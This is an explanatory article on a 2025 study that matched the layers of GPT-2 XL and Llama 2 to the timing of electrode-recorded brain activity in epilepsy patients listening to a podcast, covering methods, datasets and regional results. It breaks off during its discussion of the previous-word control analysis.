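# The Goldstein study of speech in the brain and the layers of language models

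## What was reported, and what a reader needs to know first

The Goldstein study compares the human brain with two large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. A language model processes each word in a series of steps called layers. The study examines whether brain activity around a spoken word goes through stages in the same order as those layers.

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), Goldstein, Ham and colleagues used the language models GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 to predict brain activity in epilepsy patients listening to a podcast. Electrodes on the surface of the patients' brains recorded the activity. For words that GPT-2 XL had guessed correctly, in three of four brain regions, early layers best predicted activity around the start of a word and deeper layers best predicted activity up to about 0.4 seconds later. The fourth region,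 nearest to where sound first reaches the cortex, did not show this order.

Ariel Goldstein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem led the work, with colleagues at Google Research, Princeton and several other institutions. The team posted a first preprint (a paper that researchers make public before peer review) in July 2022 and a second, *The Temporal Structure of Language Processing in the Human Brain*, on 11 October 2023. The second preprint covered only GPT-2 XL, but its main correlations are the same as those in the final paper. The team later added Llama 2 and a comparison with traditional linguistic features. *Nature Communications* received the manuscript on 17 July 2024, accepted it on 14 October 2025 and published it on 26 November 2025.

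A version of the university's release, by Steigman (2025), in *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*, carries the date 8 December 2025. Wide coverage came only after another release on 21 January 2026, which HealthDay (2026) turned into a news story the next day. Some retellings then moved the discovery itself to January, among them Space Daily's *In January 2026, scientists reported that the human brain processes spoken language* (2026). Five claims recur in the release and the coverage:

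- Early layers of the models match early brain responses, and deeper layers match later ones.
- The sequence runs from "basic features of speech" to context, in HealthDay's words, or "from raw sound up to meaning", in Space Daily's.
- Phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and morphemes (the smallest parts of words that carry meaning, such as "un-" or "-ing") predict brain activity less well than the models do.
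- The findings challenge theories in which understanding rests on rules and fixed symbols.
- The full dataset is public, so that other researchers can test rival theories on it.

### How a language model handles a word

GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 both learned by predicting the next word. Given some text, each model assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, a program runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal settings to make that word slightly more probable. Nobody writes grammar rules into the model. Whatever it learns about grammar, meaning or the world, it learns because that improves its predictions. Both models process only text, so the researchers gave them a transcript of the podcast, not the audio.

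Models calculate with numbers, so they represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers. Words with similar uses get similar lists. In older, static embeddings, such as the widely used GloVe set, "bark" has the same list whether the sentence is about a dog or a tree. A contextual embedding depends on the words that came before, so "bark" gets a different list in each sentence. GPT-2 XL produces a new contextual embedding of 1,600 numbers at every layer.

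Each layer does two things. A self-attention step gathers information from the words so far, giving more weight to some than to others. A feedforward step then transforms the numbers at each position in the text separately. The layer does not replace the list it received with these results; it adds them on:

h(n) = h(n−1) + a(n) + f(n)

where h(n−1) is the list that comes out of the previous layer, a(n) is the contribution of self-attention at layer n, and f(n) is the contribution of the feedforward step. Engineers call this arrangement a residual connection. After the last layer the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next word.

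The 48 embeddings GPT-2 XL produces for a word are therefore one running total read at 48 points, and neighbouring layers have much in common. If layer 20 predicts a brain response well, layer 21 will usually predict it nearly as well. So the differences that matter for the Goldstein study are small ones between very similar predictors, spread over the whole depth of the model.

Layer 30 of a language model is computed after layer 29, but a layer's number doesn't correspond to any particular time after a word begins, such as 100 or 300 milliseconds. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the order of the layers matches the timing of brain activity, so this is a hypothesis that has to be tested.

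OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019 and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and both are far behind the models of late 2026. The method needs the numbers inside every layer, which outside researchers can read only when a developer has released the model itself, so it can't be used on commercial models that return only text. Larger open models are available, though. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, a study from September 2026, covered models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model) and found that the larger ones predicted brain activity better. That finding is about the quality of the predictions and doesn't show whether the layers of a current model would peak in the same order.

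### Ways of recording the brain

Electrocorticography, or ECoG, records brain activity through electrodes that surgeons place directly on the surface of the brain, under the skull. They do this for medical reasons, to find where an epilepsy patient's seizures start, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while they are in hospital. Clinicians decide where the electrodes go, so researchers get dense coverage of some areas and none of others. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of these recordings from nine patients who heard the same podcast that Goldstein's team used. Most of the electrodes are about 2 millimetres across and 5 or 10 millimetres apart, and the shared recordings have 512 samples per second.

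The voltage under an electrode fluctuates at many frequencies at once. Goldstein's team, like many others, kept only the fluctuations between 70 and 200 cycles per second, called the high-gamma band, and measured their strength from moment to moment. That strength rises and falls with the firing rate of nearby neurons, which makes it a convenient measure of how active a small patch of cortex is. Using only this band is a simplification, because slower rhythms may also carry linguistic information, as Zada and colleagues point out.

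The electrodes that matter for the study are in four regions on the side of the brain. Two of these regions are in the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the upper edge of the temporal lobe, roughly level with the ear. Its middle part (mSTG) adjoins the early auditory cortex and responds to the sounds of speech. Many researchers associate the anterior part (aSTG), further forward, with recognising words and combining them into phrases. They associate the temporal pole (TP), at the front tip of the lobe, with knowledge of what words mean, partly because damage there can erode that knowledge. The fourth region, the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG), is in the lower part of the frontal lobe and contains Broca's area. Earlier work connects it with syntax, the way words combine into sentences, although Goldstein and colleagues noted in the 2023 preprint that recent studies find syntax there closely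 linked to meaning in context.

These are working descriptions, and the regions overlap in what they respond to, but the podcast recordings roughly fit them. Zada and colleagues found that acoustic and phonetic features predicted activity well in the early auditory cortex and mSTG, while parts of speech and static embeddings predicted it well along the superior temporal gyrus and into the IFG. Contextual embeddings from GPT-2 XL gave the best predictions overall, except in the early auditory cortex after a word had begun, where acoustic features did better.

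Most research on language in the brain uses methods that leave the skull closed, and each has a drawback. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by currents in neurons, millisecond by millisecond. *Language at a glance*, a study of readers who saw three-word stimuli for 300 milliseconds, used MEG to put the start of the temporal cortex's response to sentences at 125 milliseconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp at similar speed. With either method, researchers have to calculate where in the brain a signal arose, and the result is never as certain as with an electrode resting on the spot.

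Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has the opposite weakness. It covers the whole brain at a resolution of a few millimetres, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by seconds. A typical scanner setting produces one image every 1.5 seconds. The podcast has about 5,000 words in half an hour, so about four words pass between images. fMRI is therefore too slow to detect a sequence that unfolds within half a second of a single word, which is why Goldstein's team used ECoG.

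### Regression and correlation

An encoding model is the link between the two kinds of numbers. It is a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each number in a word's embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted activity = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the numbers in the embedding, and the b's are weights. A standard procedure chooses the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the recorded activity. Because the formula is only a weighted sum, a good prediction means the embedding already contains the relevant information in a form that such a sum can extract.

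With enough weights a regression can fit anything, noise included. An embedding of 1,600 numbers and a podcast with fewer than 2,000 words in the category of interest would be a recipe for that. Researchers guard against it by shortening the embedding or by penalising large weights, and above all by scoring the formula on words it has not seen. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted activity p and actual activity a across those words:

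r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²]

A bar over a variable means its average. The correlation is 1 when the two variables rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one rises in perfect proportion as the other falls.

Goldstein's team also used correlation for a second purpose, which is easy to confuse with the first. For each layer, they found the lag (the time relative to the start of a word) at which that layer's encoding model scored highest. They then correlated those lags with the layers' depth. This lag-layer correlation measures how closely the peak lags follow layer depth. It can be close to 1 even if all the encoding models predict brain activity poorly, so a high value isn't evidence that a language model accounts for most of what the brain does.

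We also can't tell from a good encoding score what in the embedding produced it. Linear encoding is still the standard tool in late 2026, and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, begins by acknowledging that this question is open. Across three listening datasets, Finn recovered the full encoding performance from 1–3% of the embedding's dimensions, which would be 16 to 48 dimensions for an embedding of 1,600 numbers. The useful directions were not the ones along which the embeddings vary most. The similarity that linear regression can detect between a language model and a listening brain seems to involve a small part of what the model computes.

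### What researchers already knew

By the time of the first preprint, several groups had matched language models to fMRI recordings layer by layer. The middle layers fit best almost everywhere, so a plot of fit against depth looks like an upside-down U. A natural guess had been that early layers would fit areas near the auditory cortex and late layers would fit areas further up, since successive layers of image-recognition networks resemble successive visual areas.

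The pattern has held up in other studies, if "middle" is taken loosely to mean any layer between the first and the last. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, a 2025 fMRI study of people in conversation, found the same curve. In MEG data, *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the best layer of Llama 2 was 3 and the best layer of GPT-2 XL was 7 of 48, well before the middle. For Goldstein's electrodes in the IFG, the best layer of GPT-2 XL was 22.

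Goldstein and colleagues conceded in the 2023 preprint that the fMRI results did not support the idea that language models capture the brain's word-by-word sequence. They proposed that the sequence might unfold over time within a single region, where fMRI would blur it. In that case, the middle layers could fit brain activity best on average, even if the early layers fit best before them and the late layers after.

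The other strand of earlier work concerns how much of the past affects a brain region's response. Hasson, Yang and colleagues, in *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), showed people in a scanner silent films that were played forwards, played backwards, or cut into pieces and shuffled. Early visual areas responded just as reliably to the shuffled versions. Several higher areas did not. Some of these needed around 12 seconds of intact film to respond reliably, and others needed around 36.

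Lerner, Honey and colleagues studied speech three years later, in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows* (2011). They defined the temporal receptive window of a patch of cortex as the length of time before a response during which incoming information can still affect that response. They shuffled the words (0.7 seconds each on average), sentences (7.7 seconds) or paragraphs (38 seconds) of a seven-minute story, and also played it backwards. For each version they measured how closely one listener's brain activity followed the other listeners'. Early auditory areas followed the sound equally well in every version. Areas further along needed whole sentences in order, and some parietal and frontal areas responded reliably only to intact paragraphs in a meaningful sequence.

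Later studies have mostly agreed, and *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, from January 2026, describes the hierarchy as widely supported. But its upper end is probably outside the regions that Goldstein's team studied. According to the review *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, the areas that need whole paragraphs lie outside the core language network and more closely resemble the networks for inward thought and for understanding other people. The review adds that the amount of information may matter more than how long it lasts.

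Goldstein and colleagues say their results recover this hierarchy, because the peaks of the different layers lay further apart in time in regions further from the auditory cortex. In the temporal pole, where the spread was widest, the first and last layers peaked about half a second apart, compared with many seconds in the scrambled stories. The quantities also differ, since a receptive window measures how far back earlier speech still affects a region's response, while a lag measures how long before or after the start of a word a given layer best predicts the region's activity. The two may well increase together from region to region, but a region could respond late to every word even if its response depended only on that word.

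## Electrodes on the brain: how layers were matched to moments

### The patients, the story and the signal

Ten epilepsy patients listened to the story. Goldstein and colleagues excluded one because the recordings contained too much epileptic activity and noise, and analysed the other nine. All nine had language in the left hemisphere, according to a Wada test, in which doctors briefly anaesthetise one half of the brain at a time. They also passed two naming tests, one with pictures and one with spoken prompts. The team argues from these test results that the study's findings should hold for other people too.

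That is a reasonable inference, though the group was mixed. Verbal comprehension scores in the preprint's table of patients range from 72 to 145, on a scale where 100 is average. Some patients had seizures that began in the left temporal lobe, close to the relevant electrodes. The study had no comparison group without epilepsy.

The patients listened to "Monkey in the Middle", a segment of about 30 minutes and 5,000 words from a November 2017 episode of *This American Life*. (The paper credits it to NPR.) A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the experiment played it from a laptop, and the patients had no other task. This is much closer to everyday listening than a list of test sentences, but the researchers had no control over the words. In ordinary speech, short words also tend to be common and easy to predict, so the researchers could not vary these properties independently.

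The analysis depends on knowing when each word starts. For the public version of the recordings, Zada and colleagues used a program to align the transcript with the audio, then checked and adjusted every word by hand. The story begins "Act one, monkey in the". *Training and evaluating encoding models*, a tutorial from Hasson Lab, the Princeton laboratory behind the recordings, lists "monkey" as starting 4.651 seconds into the audio, "in" at 4.951 and "the" at 5.051.

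The nine patients had 1,339 electrodes between them, 1,106 on the left hemisphere and 233 on the right. Goldstein and colleagues discarded 66 with faulty recordings. In the rest, they cut out extreme spikes and filled the gaps by interpolation. They then removed the signal common to all the electrodes, since a fluctuation that appears everywhere probably doesn't come from the cortex under any one electrode. Next they measured the strength of the high-gamma band, leaving out frequencies with interference from mains electricity, and smoothed the result over 50 milliseconds. This gave each electrode one number for every moment of the story.

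### Choosing electrodes without circular reasoning

Most of the electrodes were on cortex that has little to do with language, so the team needed a rule for deciding which to keep. Keeping the electrodes whose activity GPT-2 XL predicts well would have been circular, because the researchers would have chosen electrodes for fitting the model's layers and then reported that fit as a finding.

The team instead chose electrodes using static GloVe embeddings, which have no layers and so can't build an order of layers into the selection. For each electrode, they fitted encoding models with GloVe at every lag and noted the best score. They then scrambled the electrode's signal, keeping its rhythms but destroying its relation to the words, and fitted the models again. They repeated this 5,000 times to find how high a score could get by chance, and kept only electrodes whose original scores were clearly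 higher, after correcting for the number tested.

This left 160 electrodes, all in the left hemisphere, over early auditory, motor and language areas. Of these, 93 were in the study's four regions: 46 in the IFG, 28 in mSTG, 13 in aSTG and 6 in the temporal pole. Seven of the nine patients had electrodes in those regions. The average for the IFG is therefore much more reliable than the one for the temporal pole. No patient had electrodes in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove further back in the temporal lobe that many researchers also link to understanding speech.

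Under this rule, an electrode is included only if its activity depends on something a static embedding contains, which is roughly the identity of the word. The rule would exclude a patch of cortex that responded purely to context, where deep layers might be expected to predict activity best. The 93 electrodes are therefore a fair sample for studying the order of layers, but they may underrepresent parts of the language areas that respond mainly to context.

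### An embedding made before the word arrives

The team ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL with up to 1,023 preceding words as context, or about six minutes of the story, and saved the embedding at each of the 48 layers. They represented each word by the embeddings from the position of the word *before* it, which affects how to interpret everything that follows.

| Word in the story | Words that can influence its embeddings | Position the embeddings come from |
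|---|---|---|
| one | Act | Act |
| monkey | Act one | one |
| in | Act one monkey | monkey |
| the | Act one monkey in | in |

GPT-2 XL works from left to right, so what it computes at "one" can't depend on the later word "monkey". The first word of the story has no embedding, because nothing comes before it. Goldstein and colleagues chose this arrangement so the model would have no advantage over listeners, who don't know a word before they hear it.

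So the 48 embeddings for "monkey" are 48 stages in working out what comes after "Act one". The team noted in the 2023 preprint that early layers still resemble the static embedding of the input word, here "one", while the last layers specialise in predicting the next word. The early embeddings for "monkey" therefore mostly describe the previous word, and the late ones predict the next. Any match in timing may have a mundane explanation, since a brain also hears the previous word first. The next section covers the team's test of a version of this explanation.

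It makes sense to analyse the words GPT-2 XL predicted correctly separately from those it didn't. If the late layers hold a forecast, it matters whether the forecast was right, and earlier studies had found better encoding for words that language models guess correctly. Of the 4,744 words in the analysis, the model ranked 1,709 (36%) first among all possible next words, and these are the predicted words. For comparison, the team used the 1,808 words that were outside the model's top five guesses. Using all the remaining words would have made the comparison group nearly twice as large as the predicted group. Because the two groups are about equal in size, a weaker result in one can't be explained by its having fewer words.

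The 1,227 words that GPT-2 XL ranked second to fifth belong to neither group, but a third analysis, of all the words together, includes them. "Predicted" refers only to GPT-2 XL's guesses, as the researchers did not ask the patients what they expected to hear next.

### One regression for every electrode, layer and lag

To keep the regression from fitting noise, the team shortened each embedding to 50 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most, and the team described each embedding by its position along the first 50. They ran PCA separately for each layer, because a joint analysis would have mixed information from different layers and made the layers harder to compare.

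PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, but Finn found that these are not the ones most useful for predicting brain activity. PCA therefore probably discarded some useful information, and it may have discarded more from some layers than from others.

For a word w, an electrode e, a layer n and a lag t, the encoding model is

y(w, e, t) ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁(w, n) + b₂z₂(w, n) + … + b₅₀z₅₀(w, n)

Here y is the strength of the high-gamma signal at electrode e, averaged over the 200 milliseconds centered on lag t. The z's are the 50 numbers left from layer n's embedding of the word. The b's are the weights, with a separate set for each combination of electrode, layer and lag. The team fitted the weights by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

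There are 161 lags, running from 2,000 milliseconds before the start of the word to 2,000 milliseconds after it in steps of 25. The score at a lag of +300 measures how well layer n's embeddings predict activity around 300 milliseconds after words begin, and the score at −300 measures the same for activity before they begin. A good score at −300 is possible because the embedding comes entirely from earlier words, which the brain has already heard.

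Neighbouring lags are far from independent. Each 200-millisecond window starts 25 milliseconds after the previous one, so the two share seven-eighths of their signal. This overlap makes the curves smooth and the peaks easier to find, but it also means that a one-step difference between two peaks is small. Goldstein and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows of 50, 100 and 300 milliseconds and still found lag-layer correlations above 0.75.

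The four-second windows of neighboring words overlap too, because the story has nearly three words per second and each window contains about eleven. For example, the moment 5.051 seconds into the audio is 400 milliseconds after the start of "monkey", 100 milliseconds after the start of "in", and exactly the start of "the". The same brain activity therefore enters the analysis at lag +400 for "monkey", +100 for "in" and 0 for "the". If the embedding of "monkey" predicts that activity, we can't tell from the regression whether the brain is processing "monkey" slowly or "monkey" carries information about the words after it.

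To score the models on words they had not been fitted to, the team divided the words into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine, and used them to predict brain activity for the tenth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once. In the group of predicted words, each fit used about 1,540 words to estimate 51 weights, or about 30 words per weight, which is ample. The score for each electrode, layer and lag is the correlation between predicted and actual activity across all the words in the group.

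In the main analysis, a little information leaked from the test part into training, because the team ran the PCA on all ten parts together. They repeated the analysis with the PCA fitted only to the nine training parts, and the results held.

For GPT-2 XL and one group of words, the number of scores is

48 layers × 161 lags × 93 electrodes = 718,704

and each of them takes ten regressions, so over seven million in all. (Llama 2, with 32 layers, needs 479,136 scores.) The regressions are so simple that this isn't much work for a computer. One layer took about three minutes, and the core analysis of predicted words about two and a half hours. The more demanding job was producing the embeddings, for which the team set aside a graphics processor and six hours.

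### From 48 curves to one correlation

Each electrode has a table of scores with 48 rows, one per layer, and 161 columns, one per lag. The team averaged these tables across the electrodes in each region. Each row of the averaged table forms a curve showing how well one layer predicts the region's activity at each lag. The curves are close to zero at both ends of the four-second window and rise around the start of the word.

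If R(n, t) is the average score of layer n at lag t, the peak lag and the lag-layer correlation are

L(n) = the lag t at which R(n, t) is highest

lag-layer correlation = the Pearson correlation between n and L(n), across all layers

A toy case shows how this works. Suppose a model has four layers and their curves peak at 50, 100, 100 and 200 milliseconds. The average layer number is 2.5 and the average peak lag is 112.5. The layers differ from their average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the lags from theirs by −62.5, −12.5, −12.5 and 87.5. Multiplying these in pairs and adding up gives 225. The squared differences add up to 5 for the layers and 11,875 for the lags, so

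r = 225 / √(5 × 11,875) ≈ 0.92

The second and third layers peak at the same time and the last one peaks rather late, but the correlation is still high. Ties are bound to happen in the real data too, because if a region's peaks are spread over 500 milliseconds, there are only 21 possible lags for 48 layers. The team also calculated Spearman correlations, which use only the rank order of the values, so a layer that peaks unusually late has less influence. In the toy case the Spearman correlation is 0.95.

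If the four layers instead peaked at 100, 125, 125 and 175 milliseconds, the correlation would again be 0.92, although the whole sequence would take 75 milliseconds rather than 150. The lag-layer correlation depends on how evenly the peaks move later with depth, not on how much later they get. The team therefore had to look separately at the spread of the peaks to compare the pace of different regions.

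The correlation has one data point per layer, however many patients took part. Neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL are nearly the same because of the residual connection, so the 48 points are not independent. A tiny p-value (the probability of getting such a high correlation by chance) is therefore much less impressive. It also doesn't measure how likely the same order would be in seven other patients, so the team ran separate tests across electrodes and patients.

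Averaging a region's electrodes gives those with high scores more influence over the shape of the curve than those with low scores, and it usually gives a patient with twenty electrodes in the region more weight than a patient with two. The average could show an orderly sequence even if few of the individual electrodes did.

### What a peak can't show

To show the order of the peaks more clearly, the team also plotted the curves after dividing each by its own maximum, so that they all reach a height of 1. This doesn't move the peaks, so it works for comparing timing alone. But it makes a layer whose best score is 0.05 look as good as one whose best score is 0.30 (to use invented numbers), so the unscaled curves are needed to see how well each layer predicts brain activity.

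When a layer's curve is low or has a broad top, a little noise can shift its highest point by 100 milliseconds or more. The lag-layer correlation still gives that layer the same weight as one with a tall, sharp peak. It also uses only the highest point of each curve, so a second, slightly lower peak at a different lag would not affect it.

When a layer's curve peaks at 200 milliseconds, that layer's embeddings are most useful for predicting brain activity around then. The peak doesn't mean that the brain starts some operation at that moment. The curve has already been rising for a while, partly because the smoothing window includes activity from 100 milliseconds on either side. The curves are also broad, and those of early and late layers overlap for most of their length, with peaks at slightly different times.

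The study also counts time from the start of each word, although words differ in length. In the tutorial's timings, "monkey" lasts 280 milliseconds and "in" lasts 60. At a lag of +100 milliseconds, a listener is still hearing "monkey" but has already heard all of "in". In their notes for users of the recordings, Zada and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that counting from the middle of each word may be a good compromise. They also point out that the brain may process information in units smaller than a word, which an analysis with one embedding per word can't follow. None of this would create an order of layers by itself, but it means that a result for "400 milliseconds after a word begins" is an average over very different situations.

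### The released data and code

Goldstein and colleagues say that the raw and processed data are in GPTology, a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub that they credit to Vader and Reichart and date 2023. The paper also links to three other repositories with code for extracting embeddings, fitting encoding models and drawing the plots. All three links are labelled "whisper", the name of a speech-recognition model that this study did not use, so the team seems to have shared the code with another project.

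Zada and colleagues' separate release, on the public brain-recording archive OpenNeuro, has much fuller documentation and appears to contain largely the same patients. Both datasets have 233 electrodes on the right hemisphere, but the study has 1,106 on the left and the release has 1,097. The preprint's table gives test scores for six patients. Five of them match patients in the release on all four scores, and the sixth matches none. The study also reports five women among its nine patients, while the release lists four. The two datasets may differ by one patient, or one of the tables may contain a mistake.

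The release has nearly everything one would need to repeat the analysis with GPT-2 XL:

- the raw recordings, and a version already reduced to the high-gamma band
- the position of each electrode on the patient's brain, except for 80 that could not be located
- the audio of the story and a transcript with the time of every word
- five sets of features, from the sound spectrum up to GPT-2 XL's embeddings

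The file of GPT-2 XL embeddings seems to cover every layer. Hasson Lab's tutorial lists its size as 1,721,998,080 bytes. The story has 5,491 tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes. At 1,600 numbers per token and 4 bytes per number, one layer takes up 35,142,400 bytes. The file is almost exactly 49 times that size, which would be the 48 layers plus the model's input.

Researchers should also be able to rebuild the split between predicted and not predicted words. Hasson Lab's *Banded ridge regression*, another of the tutorials, shows that the transcript records where GPT-2 XL ranked each token that came next. The model ranked the correct token first for 30.9% of tokens, compared with 36% of words in the study. Because the first figure counts tokens rather than words, anyone repeating the study would have to decide how to treat a word that GPT-2 XL divides into several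 tokens. The tutorial also has 5,136 words, while the study has 4,744, so it may be hard to reproduce the exact set of 1,709 predicted words.

The release describes no embeddings from Llama 2, so a researcher would have to run that model on the transcript. Hasson Lab's *Getting word embeddings* shows how to do this with a small, 12-layer version of GPT-2. Zada and colleagues mark which electrodes had bad recordings but don't mention a list of the 160 that passed the GloVe test, so a researcher would have to repeat that selection too.

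The tutorials also use a different procedure from the study. They keep all 1,600 numbers in the embedding and limit the weights with a penalty (ridge regression), whereas the study shortened the embedding to 50 numbers. They fit the model on one half of the story and test it on the other, and they use only layer 24. The tutorial on encoding models also pairs each word with the embedding stored under that word, not the one stored under the word before. Running the tutorials' procedure on all 48 layers and comparing the peaks would therefore be a related analysis, and a different result wouldn't necessarily count against the original. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *ecog zada2025 gpt2 xl*, a downloadable set of ready-made encoding models, comes from the same recordings and also uses only layer 24.

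A third release from Princeton, *ECoG Data of 8 Subjects Listening to a Podcast* (2025), covers eight patients and 5,013 words. It is easier to handle because the recordings are already cut into lags, but it includes only one GPT-2 XL embedding per word, so anyone comparing layers would first have to extract embeddings from the other layers.

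## What the electrodes showed, and which simpler explanations were tested

### The order in each region

About half of the electrodes were in the IFG, so that region provided the most data. For predicted words, layer 5 of GPT-2 XL peaked first there, followed by layer 25 and then layer 45. Across all 48 layers, the correlation between layer number and peak lag was 0.85 (Spearman 0.80), although several groups of layers peaked at the same lag. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the recordings may be too coarse in time to separate these layers, or that the model's 48 steps may not correspond one by one to changes in the brain.

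The lag-layer correlations for GPT-2 XL varied a good deal between regions and between groups of words:

| Region | Electrodes | Predicted words (1,709) | Not predicted words (1,808) | All words (4,744) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mSTG | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| aSTG | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| IFG | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| TP | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The headline finding comes from the predicted words. For these, the Spearman correlations in aSTG and TP are 0.94 and 0.96, slightly higher than the Pearson ones, so a few layers with extreme peaks can't be responsible. (The hand-built linguistic features that the team tried for comparison showed no such order.)

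In the final paper's discussion, Goldstein and colleagues write that the results "were reproduced for both predicted and not predicted words". For the not predicted words, the order held in the IFG and, more weakly, in the temporal pole, but it vanished in aSTG, where the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.09. The team acknowledges this exception in the paper's methods section and in the appendix to the 2023 preprint.

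One possible reason is that the late layers encode a wrong prediction for these words, and so contain less information about the word the patient actually hears. Their curves are then lower and flatter, and noise can shift the peaks. This would affect the IFG least, because it has 46 electrodes to average over, while aSTG has only 13. But the temporal pole has six and kept some of its order, so the number of electrodes can't fully explain the differences between regions.

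Even in the IFG, the early layers peaked around the start of predicted words but around 300 milliseconds after the start of words that were not predicted. The team reads this delay as a sign of extra processing when a word is surprising. Both the preprint and the paper report that the shift was significant in 9 of the first 12 layers, at a corrected threshold of 0.01. The preprint's table supports a slightly weaker claim. Its two columns of values seem to have swapped labels, since the values labelled as corrected are smaller than the uncorrected ones, and correcting for multiple tests can't make a value smaller. With the labels switched back, 8 of the first 12 layers pass, at a threshold of 0.05.

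Of the later layers, only layer 17 showed a reliable shift. If the early layers moved to 300 milliseconds and most of the late ones stayed roughly where they were, the sequence must have spanned much less time for surprising words. A correlation of 0.81 doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how far apart the peaks are.

### How far apart the peaks were

For predicted words, the peaks were furthest apart in the temporal pole (TP), where layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. The team compared regions with Levene's test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are equally scattered. The peak lags were more scattered in aSTG than in mSTG (F = 48.1, p < 0.01) and more scattered in TP than in aSTG (F = 5.8, p < 0.02). The team places the IFG between aSTG and TP.

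The wide scatter of the peaks in the temporal pole is unlikely to be noise, even with only six electrodes there, because noise would not line the peaks up by layer depth, and their correlation with depth is 0.93. A more serious worry is that six electrodes may not represent the region.

The team also compared timing in the two parts of Broca's area, BA44 and BA45, because earlier work had suggested that it might vary across the IFG. The average peak lag was 155 milliseconds in BA44 and 152 in BA45. In a Bayesian test, the data were about six times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The electrodes did not adequately cover the neighbouring area BA47.

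The two parts of Broca's area could match on average and still differ layer by layer. The test compared the two peak lags of each layer and gave a t-value of 0.26. Calculating from that value and the published averages, which are rounded, the differences for single layers had a standard deviation of roughly 80 milliseconds. So a given layer could easily peak 80 milliseconds earlier in one part than in the other. This suggests how uncertain a single peak lag is, even in the region with the most electrodes.

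### The best layer, and a second model

Knowing which layer best predicts a region's activity doesn't reveal when it does so. In the IFG, the best layer was 22, in the middle of the model. The preprint's table of best layers lists layer 24 for the same region and words, perhaps because the team averaged the electrodes differently. For predicted words, the table lists layer 17 for aSTG and layer 22 for both mSTG and the temporal pole. The best layer therefore doesn't get deeper with distance from the auditory cortex.

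Middle layers also match brain activity best in other models. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used the public podcast recordings and fMRI data, and found that the best-matching layers of six language models lay between 40% and 70% of the way through. They attribute this to the richness of the middle layers, which combine the largest number of abstract features of the text. They kept only each model's best lag, so their results don't show whether the peaks follow the order of the layers.

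Goldstein's team repeated the timing analysis with Llama 2. They report that the order appeared again in the IFG, and they plot the results for all four regions in the supplement, but the main text gives no correlations for Llama 2. Llama 2 is a newer model with a different number of layers, so the finding doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-2 XL. But the patients, the story and the brain recordings were the same, and Llama 2 also processes text from left to right and was trained to predict the next word. Anything misleading about the recordings, or about models of this kind, would therefore affect both results.

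### No clear order near the auditory cortex

Much of the coverage in January 2026 described a sequence that begins with sound. Of the four regions, the mSTG is the closest to early auditory cortex, so the start of such a sequence would be most likely to appear there. For predicted words, the mSTG's correlation was −0.24 (p = 0.09). The Debrief did report that early auditory areas showed little or no such structure.

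Goldstein and colleagues found particularly strong encoding in the mSTG, especially with the middle layers, so a weak signal doesn't explain the result there. The layers' peaks were much closer together than in the aSTG. When peaks are that close, moving a few of them by one or two 25-millisecond steps can change the sign of the correlation. The team suggests that the mSTG responds more to the sounds of speech than to words as units, and that models with acoustic input might describe it better.

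The language models received a transcript, so they couldn't have supplied a sequence that starts from sound. The input to layer 1 is a list of numbers for a written word, with no information about pitch, loudness or the speaker's voice. When an early layer peaks first in the IFG, information close to the identity of a word has matched earlier brain activity, and information that depends more on context has matched later activity. Such a result can fairly be summarized as a progression from words to context, but not from raw sound to meaning.

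The lack of order in the mSTG was found only when predicted and not predicted words were analyzed separately. With all 4,744 words, the correlation there was 0.56, which is highly significant by the usual formula. Having nearly three times as many words may have made each peak lag more precise, so that a faint order became visible. Alternatively, pooling the two kinds of words may have produced the order. They differ in length and frequency, and the layers may separate them to different degrees, which could shift the layers' peaks. Neither explanation requires the models to represent sound.

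### The previous-word explanation

*Correspondence between the layered structure of deep language models and temporal structure* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2022), the first preprint, already contained the main correlations. In February 2023 the team posted a revision with the note "Adding control analyses". In the final paper, the team tests the most obvious rival explanation, which follows from where the embeddings come from.

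The embeddings for "monkey" come from the position of the preceding word, "one", so the early layers mostly represent "one" and the late layers represent a prediction of the next word. Patients also hear "one" before "monkey", so the peaks could follow the same order even if nothing in the brain resembled the model's intermediate steps.

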